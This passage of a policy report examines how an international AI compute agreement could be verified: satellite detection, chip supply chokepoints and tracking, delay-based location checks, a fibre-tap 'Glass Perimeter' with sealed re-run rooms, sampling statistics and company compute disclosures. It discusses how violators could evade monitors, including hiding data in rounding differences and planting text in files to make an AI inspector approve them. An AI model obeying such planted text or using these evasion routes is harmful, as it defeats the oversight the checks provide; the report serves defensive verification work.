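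An agreement can grant some of this access in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, with inspections of suspect sites. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they look for undeclared facilities using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own, more limited, analysis. For AI, inspectors would use the images to justify requesting a visit, and then check on site whether the building is a data centre or something else, such as a cold-storage warehouse.

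### When the owner is hiding it

Everything in the table applies to data centres whose owners aren't trying to hide them. When owners do try, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at finding sites of 10,000. They consider a site of 100,000 difficult to hide but conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of any size in that range. There are enough chips with no known owner to fill such a site.

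Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. If each method missed 40 per cent of sites and their failures were independent, together they would miss only 16 per cent. The gain would be smaller against a careful government. A government that disguises a site's cooling will probably try to hide its electricity use too, so the two methods will tend to miss the same sites.

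*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites would be unlikely to detect the running site's heat except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up its hum, which would sound much like other electrical equipment at sea. Construction would be far easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and monitors can track them. Repairs would also be easy to notice. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults need a technician on site.

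Teague and colleagues think a violator would more likely build underground or in an ordinary industrial building than underwater, because construction there attracts less attention and repairs are simple. They also argue that a state would draw suspicion if it rejected a treaty clause allowing underwater sensors. A refusal might raise suspicion, but it would prove little, because navies have their own reasons to keep foreign microphones away from their coasts.

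### The secret hall

The 10-megawatt hall in the running example is at the limit of what monitors can expect to find. If the state builds it with the usual cooling towers beside a small new building, satellites have a good chance of recording it, and an analyst would have reason to ask questions. If the state disguises the hall, the evidence gives no reason to expect that images alone would reveal it.

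Images of building work could give a long warning, because a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Heat and electricity use give very little warning, because they become unusual only when the chips start running, and the hall passes MIRI's limit 56 hours later. A monthly electricity bill would arrive after the run was over. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same hall would last long enough for several bills, repeated infrared images and a request for an inspection.

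## Chip supply chokepoints and the tracking of chips, cargo and purchases

Monitors may never find a disguised hall, but they can try to keep chips from reaching it. This relies on premise 2, that a prohibited action needs inputs that pass through few points. New AI chips fit the premise well because a handful of companies carry out the hardest steps in making them. Chips that people already own, or can rent from another country, fit it badly.

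### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip starts as a design, most often from Nvidia. A factory uses light to print the design onto silicon discs, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with EUV light. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make almost all advanced processors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at more than 90 per cent in 2023.

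The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms produce this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no other supplier that can do this at a comparable scale and with a comparable share of working chips.

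| Stage | Who does it | What monitors could count | What a government or supplier could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Machines delivered and their locations | New machines, spare parts, servicing |
| Processors | Almost all by TSMC | Silicon discs processed, working processors on each | Production of an unapproved design |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold, and to whom | Deliveries of memory |
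| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number | Packaging for an unapproved customer |
| Servers and delivery | Server makers, freight companies | Chips in each server, declared destination | Export licence, customs release |

Inspectors can check counts from different stages of production against each other. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so 5 million stacks should yield a million chips. If TSMC reports only 900,000, it would have to show 500,000 unused or ruined stacks. Software could run this comparison every day for every type of chip. A factory hiding output would then need false records from several companies in several countries.

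Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime built on this concentration. Monitors track each chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre, and governments by default refuse any transfer of chips or chip-making equipment outside the regime. If monitors cannot track a factory, it must stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures technically sufficient today, because in the worst case governments could halt all production of new chips. This would also cut off every lawful buyer, and they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis.

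Suppliers keep some control over chipmaking machines after delivery, because the machines need parts and skilled maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use this control. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the bill would restrict sales of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and such companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version banned the servicing outright. Refusing maintenance has no effect until something wears out, so it limits future production but does not affect chips already made.

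### How far chips resemble fissile material

Nuclear safeguards also rely on a scarce input. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, few plants can make either, and inspectors keep accounts of both.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two respects. First, chips come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas inspectors at a large nuclear plant have to measure powders and liquids, and small measurement errors can add up to a bomb's worth of material. Second, no state makes the most advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers, whereas a determined state can mine and enrich uranium by itself with decades-old technology, as several have done.

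Other differences between chips and plutonium favour the violator. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb requires 8 kilograms of plutonium, and physics keeps that figure roughly constant. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a stock of chips too small to matter now may be large enough in three years. Chips are also harder to detect in transit, because they don't emit radiation that port detectors can pick up, as plutonium does. Inspecting a processor afterwards doesn't reveal whether it was used in a prohibited run.

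Almost nobody has a civilian reason to buy plutonium, but thousands of companies have good reasons to buy AI chips, so monitors cannot treat possession of chips as suspicious. A bomb maker must also possess the plutonium, whereas a violator can use chips remotely. A company in China, for example, can train a model on servers it rents in Malaysia. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that American lawmakers worry about both remote access and purchases through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Customs checks cannot stop remote access, because only data crosses the border.

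### Where the existing chips are

An account of AI chips should balance like an account of nuclear material:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped.

No such register exists yet, and the nearest public substitute is Epoch AI's records of chip owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use these records to estimate a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Factories have kept producing chips since then, so these totals are out of date and probably too low.

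Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. That last figure is their judgment rather than a count. Firms that never announced a purchase probably hold most of the million, so it is only a rough ceiling on how many chips somebody could be hiding. If each chip matches an H100, a million would fill 100 halls like the one in the running example. Working together at half speed, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 34 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three weeks. At a single site they would draw about a gigawatt, which would be very hard to conceal, so a violator would more plausibly divide them among smaller sites.

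Plan A assumes that the American and Chinese governments would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A large improvement on Epoch's 78 per cent is reasonable to expect, because governments can demand sales records and question buyers, which Epoch cannot. Even so, the remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for 30 halls. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough, since a company that admits to owning 50,000 may still keep 10,000 of them in an undeclared building.

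The search for hidden chips has one advantage over the search for bomb factories. If states control new production, they have to account for existing chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can join the hidden stock. Each month the agreement is delayed adds more chips that nobody tracked from the factory.

### Measuring a chip's location by delay

A register says where a chip should be. Location verification tests whether it is there, and most proposals use the time that a message takes to travel:

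1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.
3. The landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

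If the round trip takes T, the chip needs at least P to compute its reply, and signals travel at speed v, then

distance ≤ v × (T − P) ÷ 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, not counting the chip's computation time, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, or 300 if a cautious verifier allows for a radio link at the speed of light. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip over fibre.

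A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, unless somebody has extracted its secret key and installed it in a device there. A slow reply is less conclusive, because congested networks and indirect cables can delay a reply from a chip that is where it should be. Satellite navigation would not be a good substitute, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

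Location verification needs little equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to update the software built into its chips, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

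*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more reserved about the cost, calling it "feasible but non-trivial". This probably differs from the IAPS estimate because CSET proposes a broader system, in which physical inspections follow up suspicious results and a certified third party runs the servers. The paper compares the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and prefers delay measurements to video inspections, inventory software and chips sent in by post. CSET also wants one body to know each chip's intended location, even after several resales, so that no chip drops out of the records between owners.

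CSET expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. One is imprecision, as CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre travels 32 kilometres and back in about a third of a millisecond. Delay measurements cannot reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart, and they do not show who is using a chip.

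These limits matter less for export controls than for a treaty. An export official mainly wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, and accuracy to within 20 miles is usually enough. Treaty inspectors need to know whether it is in the declared data centre or in an undeclared hall across town. In the running example, the state could buy its chips legally, register them at a declared site and move 10,000 of them ten miles away, and every reply would still arrive on time. Inspectors would have to visit the declared site, preferably at short notice, and compare serial numbers with the register. They would also need landmarks inside the country that its government could not tamper with.

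### Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has made a form of location checking a condition of some sales. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the aim is to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from server data and communication delays, and customers can use the results in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency.

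Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the 20.2 million counted worldwide. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for customers that decline. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so they don't cover the older H100s that already fill many data centres. Voltgrid News also cites a warning from the news site Tech Times that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

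The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement, but it was not law as of 4 December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), and Faisal describes this as the last approval leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when they were added to the bill in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

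The Act is weaker than the phrase "chip tracking" implies. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Either delay measurements or periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for each visit. The objection holds for any regime that relies on audits alone. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, adds in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The Act therefore improves detection but does not require a way to disable diverted chips.

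The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has questioned whether even this much is possible, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the opposite, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on that account, but it would be hard for the company to argue that tracking is infeasible while imposing Fleet Intelligence on its customers. Tech Policy Press published a broader criticism, that the bill does not suit the complexity of the chip trade or the way companies deploy and move chips. This criticism applies more to chips that pass through several resellers than to chips that a cloud company buys directly and keeps in one place.

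### Cargo, resale and purchase records

Before a chip is switched on, only paperwork and physical inspection can show where it is going. Exporters declare the type, weight, value and destination of their goods, and the importing country keeps its own records. An analyst can compare these records with each other and with the electricity supply. If a country imports enough servers to draw 50 megawatts but its known data centres can power only 20 megawatts' worth, the rest are in storage, in an undeclared building or abroad.

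Tracking large ships by the identity and position they broadcast does little to help monitor chips, because chips are light enough to move by air. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 10,000 chips in the secret hall weigh about 160 tonnes with their servers, and two large cargo aircraft could deliver them. An EUV machine is much easier to follow because it fills dozens of freight containers and needs specialists to install it.

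Purchases are easier to trace. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, the hall's chips cost roughly $310 million. An order that size from a new company with no customers ought to attract attention. The violator can instead use 1,000 buyers who each order ten chips, which is below the 16-chip threshold for registration in MIRI's draft. Software can look for buyers that share a director, an address, a bank account or a freight agent, but it will also flag honest resellers and university purchasing groups, whose orders look similar.

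Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that U.S. authorities secretly placed trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to reach China. The trackers can help build criminal cases, but investigators must already suspect a shipment to know it is worth tracking.

Smuggling continues despite these efforts. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his prepared statement, Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's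 opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

A larger case involved TSMC, the tightest chokepoint. American rules bar the Chinese company Huawei from TSMC's advanced production, but Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. The arrangement came to light in October 2024 after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC processor inside one of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei said it had made nothing through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions. Even if each chip had only a quarter of an H100's capacity, 2 million of them would match the capacity of 50 of the secret halls.

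TSMC knew what chips it was making and how many, but not whom they were for. A check at the factory could have compared the submitted design with Huawei's existing products before production started, a task software can do well. The discovery also depended on Huawei putting the chips into products that an outsider could buy and dismantle. TechInsights could not examine chips that a state kept in a secret facility.

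### What weakens the chokepoints

China is building its own supply of AI chips. Huawei designs the chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them on older lithography machines that need several passes to print a fine pattern, which is slower and produces more defects. If China joins the agreement, inspectors can count chips at SMIC as they would at TSMC, but otherwise every improvement at SMIC reduces what foreign suppliers can withhold. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because of its size and complexity. They add that even a future factory for simpler chips would be easier to find than the data centres those chips would supply.

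Governments can also loosen a chokepoint by allowing sales. Newsday reported on American rules that let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved customers in China, over the objections of Democratic senators. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, but policy reversed direction within months even though the supply chain stayed just as concentrated. Parties to a treaty would need to set the conditions for sale in advance, or each change of government could alter which chips can be sold.

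The chips already in circulation are a more lasting problem, because no control at ASML or TSMC reaches them. Even if a tenth of a hidden stock wore out each year, the stock would become 2.7 times as useful annually if better methods tripled what the remaining chips could achieve. Chip controls can stop a hidden stock from growing and make spare parts scarce, which gives inspectors a limited time to search for it.

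Training spread over many sites also weakens the chokepoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists large, decentralised collections of chips, along with hidden data centres, among the things verifiers must rule out. Such a collection might contain no tracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but expect training methods that need little communication to make these cards more useful. In raw speed, about six of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards equal one H100. Shops sell these cards to anyone, and some 600 of them could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight months if slow connections did not hold them back. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take nearly 400,000 cards, along with the power and cables to run them as one machine. Sellers would notice a purchase that large, so control of the chip supply can support a limit of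 10²⁷ FLOP much more firmly than one of 10²⁴.

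## Checking what a data centre is computing

The state in the running example can put its 10,000 chips in a declared data centre rather than hide them, let inspectors count them, and lie about what they are doing. An inspector in the machine room would see the same racks, cables and fans whether the chips were training a banned model or answering customers' questions, and the chips can draw a similar amount of power in both cases.

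The verifier could find out what a data centre is computing by reading everything on its machines, but no operator would allow it. The machines hold the operator's models and training code and its customers' private messages, and the verifier would be working for a rival government.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's task into four checks: that the declared computations took place as claimed, that the models and data involved meet the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. Satellites and chip registers help mainly with the last check. The other three concern work inside data centres that the inspectors already know about.

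The rules determine how detailed the evidence has to be. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, argues that totals such as the FLOP used for training are too coarse, because they give little information about whether a company ran only approved models or used an approved model for fraud. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each job. The hardest breach to detect is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose, and a system that could detect it would also detect unapproved models and secret training. A treaty that only caps training could be verified with less detailed evidence.

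### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer depends on something different being trustworthy.

| Layer | How it would work | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | The chip's designers and manufacturers |
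| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The devices, their cabling and a secure cluster that analyses the data |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and secure chips re-run parts of the declared work to see whether the total adds up | The meters, the secure chips and the estimate of how much work the power should produce |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Staff who know about a breach and dare to report it |
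| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | The interviewers' ability to spot a lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | The state's own agencies, whose findings other countries can hardly check |

Each layer in its full form could verify compliance without the others, so a state that used several would have some redundancy. But the layers are only partly independent, because network taps and analog sensors both need a small, secure computing cluster for the analysis, and both fail if somebody gets past the guards.

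Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could introduce them soonest. They work less well against a government that can run a secret project with a few loyal engineers. Technical checks don't depend on staff being willing to disclose a violation, but a violator could probably get around them until research makes substantial progress.

Rival states also struggle to agree on a chip that both can trust. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the trace impurities in its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

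### The Glass Perimeter

Cankaya proposes a design in which each side relies on its own computers, and both sides inspect the glass fibre that connects them. The design does not need chips that both sides trust. Since August 2026 it has also been called "Glass Perimeter".

Checking what a data centre is computing relies heavily on an optical splitter. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering through one fibre leaves through two. It contains no programmable electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

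The design also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Once a computer has hashed the operator's traffic, the operator cannot substitute different traffic later.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure that the chips can exchange data with the outside world only through a few monitored fibres.
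2. A device that the verifier supplies calculates hashes of all the traffic on those fibres. It cuts the traffic into fixed slices and cannot tell where one answer ends and the next begins, which keeps it simple and hard to attack.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier, and a splitter gives the operator a copy. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.
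4. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which lists the job that each slice belongs to.
5. At any later time, the verifier picks slices at random and sends the request over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The operator delivers the original traffic to the sealed room, along with the model and the settings. Computers there check the traffic against the hashes.
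7. The computers run the job again and compare the result with the recorded answer. Software then judges whether the agreement allowed the job.
8. The room contains at least three computers: the operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. If all of them reach the same conclusion, a short signed verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the job or the settings, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but that cheating becomes safer if the operator can always blame a fault. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and the draft does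 not settle that procedure.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust. A small, trusted computer therefore gives the fast chip the model and the question, but not the recorded answer, and then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match without access to the recorded answer.

Either side might also try to hide messages in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites the parts of each packet that the sender can set freely. It fills them with random numbers that neither side controls, because each side commits to a number before seeing the other's and the gateway combines the two.

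Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the sealed room. CIVET, a system for checking warheads, analyses radiation from a weapon and shows inspectors only a yes or no. The room in a data centre would have to be at least as secure against leaks, because it would hold the operator's models alongside a rival's programmable computers. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The verifier can leak one bit each time it makes its computer give a different result from the others, so the parties would also have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

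### How many checks are enough

The verifier re-runs only a small sample of the traffic. Let p be the share of the traffic that breaches the agreement. A slice picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n slices are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest p that is still plausible after n clean checks, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

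If n random checks find no breach, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 3/n of the traffic is in breach. With 300 checks the limit is 1 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 0.03 per cent. A site with a million chips needs no more checks than a site with a thousand, because the limit depends only on the number of checks.

The same arithmetic gives a cheater's risk of being caught. If 1 per cent of the traffic is in breach, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case. If 0.1 per cent is in breach, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A cheater who continues at that lower rate for ten days, with 300 checks a day, has a 95 per cent chance of being caught.

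The rule assumes that a check detects any breach in the slice it examines. If checks detect only half of these breaches, the limits double to 2 per cent and 0.06 per cent. A re-run can reliably show which model produced an answer, but software that judges what the answer was for will make more mistakes. False alarms also complicate the rule. If one clean slice in a thousand looks suspicious, 10,000 checks a day produce about ten false alarms, and somebody has to resolve them before the verifier can say that no check failed.

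Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, might one day replace the sealed room. They let the operator prove that a model produced a given answer without showing the verifier the model. In one demonstration that Cankaya describes, a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 93 chips could prove 10,000 such passes a day. That is a small number of chips for a large data centre, but leading models are much bigger and would need more. These proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions, so a proof does not yet reproduce a chip's output exactly.

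### What a clean sample leaves open

The 3/n rule limits the share of monitored traffic that is in breach, which can differ greatly from the share of computing that is in breach. A secret training run may send almost nothing out of the building until it ends. Taps at the boundary are meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps do not directly prevent the work itself.

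Even that is difficult, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question when chips add up numbers in a different order. If the verifier tolerates such differences, an operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator running a very large cluster at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. The operator could not hide data this way if every re-run reproduced the original answer exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the operator records details such as the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together.

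Power meters can detect some of what the taps miss. If 10,000 of a declared data centre's 100,000 chips are secretly training a model, the declared work will be about a tenth less than the site's electricity use implies. Secret training on 1,000 chips would be much harder to distinguish from measurement error.

A small share of prohibited use can also be too much. Suppose, generously, that the share of traffic matches the share of computing. In the data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, which would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. At 0.03 per cent, a violator has 30 chips and needs a little over two years, so 10,000 checks would enforce that limit fairly well. They would protect much less well against a single dangerous answer. If a service gives a billion answers a day, 0.03 per cent is 300,000 answers, and one set of instructions for making a pathogen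 could be among them.

Random checks also happen after the computation, so they are not an execution gate. To make them one, the operator would have to hold back every answer until the sealed room had re-run it, which would take about as much computing as the data centre uses. An audit in the first week could still stop a training run that lasts months, but it might be too late for one that passes the limit after 56 hours. One advantage of late checks is that the verifier can return to old records with better software, so a cheater has to fool future checks as well as present ones.

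Training is harder to check than inference. During inference, a few hundred chips can form a closed unit, and the verifier can re-run each question separately. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster or the taps may have to handle far more data. A re-run would start from a saved copy of the partly trained model and could need a cluster of similar size. Training methods that need little communication between groups of chips might allow smaller re-runs, if the training is exactly reproducible.

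The Glass Perimeter is therefore best suited to the kind of work least relevant to a limit on training. It could still help enforce such a limit by confirming that chips the operator declares for inference are running inference.

### Company disclosures of compute use

A less ambitious approach starts with the companies' own records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks almost any slowdown short of switching the chips off would need these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored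 machines.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the procedure. The company logs every job's owner, chip type and running time, plus the code and data for research jobs. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not making AI more capable.

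In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. One that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for this and 51 per cent to serve customers. The company could slow down in this way without switching off any chips, and it could earn money from the compute it moved.

Dean and Larsen say that this basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast for a system with those measures, not an estimate of how accurate companies' present records are. If it means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20 per cent for capability research might be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more than it reported.

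That might be acceptable in an agreement to slow down, but it is too loose for a strict ban. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips. At half speed, those chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten hours and 10²⁷ in about 13 months.

The accuracy of the disclosures depends on who writes the logs. In the Glass Perimeter, the verifier's device fingerprints the traffic before the operator can change the record, whereas auditors of these disclosures start with a database that the company built. Dean and Larsen say the remaining risks include deceptive executives, conspiracies unknown to the leadership, and misclassified research. They want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty, such as in financial reports. A chief executive who is liable for the figures has a reason to check them, but a government that is cheating on a treaty would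 be very unlikely to prosecute the companies helping it.

The categories are uncertain too. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capability research precisely, and they count work that improves both safety and capability as capability research. This closes a loophole but makes some useful safety research count against the limit. Some customers also pay for a service that keeps no record of their messages, so the log for these jobs includes how much text the model processed but no transcript for an auditor to read.

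### Where AI does the classifying

Much of the checking needs no AI. A computer can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing the model's hash with the hashes on the list. Judging what a job was for takes more than comparing hashes, and thousands of checks a day would be too many for people to review. Cankaya wants automated inspectors for this work and describes three existing systems that do something similar.

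Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's model Claude readings of a machine's power use, memory, temperature and activity. Claude estimated whether the machine was training or running a model and how large the model was, and cited the signals it had relied on. These readings reveal little about the operator's secrets, but they also don't show what the work is for. Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how customers use Claude, analyses the content of conversations. Anthropic's staff see only summaries, and the company has deliberately not connected Clio to automatic enforcement.

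In *Agentic Witnessing*, a language model reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a thousand questions would reveal no more than 2,000 bits, far too little to copy a model. However, the operator can choose what the files say and might plant text that instructs the AI inspector to approve them. An AI inspector also has to recognise deliberately disguised jobs, which is harder than sorting ordinary ones. Cankaya lists resistance to such tricks as an open problem, and notes that the inspector needs only a good chance of detection and few false alarms. Random checks give it many chances to catch a breach, so it can still deter operators if it misses half the breaches, but not if they can get any job approved by planting the right sentence.

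### What engineers have built

Most of the parts needed to check what a data centre is computing exist separately. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from data at full speed. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces a chip's rounding errors for Qwen3 4B, a small public model, but the software is not yet efficient.

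The complete gateway exists only as a design and a simulation. The main uncertainty is whether the assembled system would withstand a government that can practise attacks on its own copy. Speed is probably a smaller obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre, but the Rice switch and commercial equipment already come close to what the gateway needs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a first hardware version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is little compared with the cost of the chips it would monitor.

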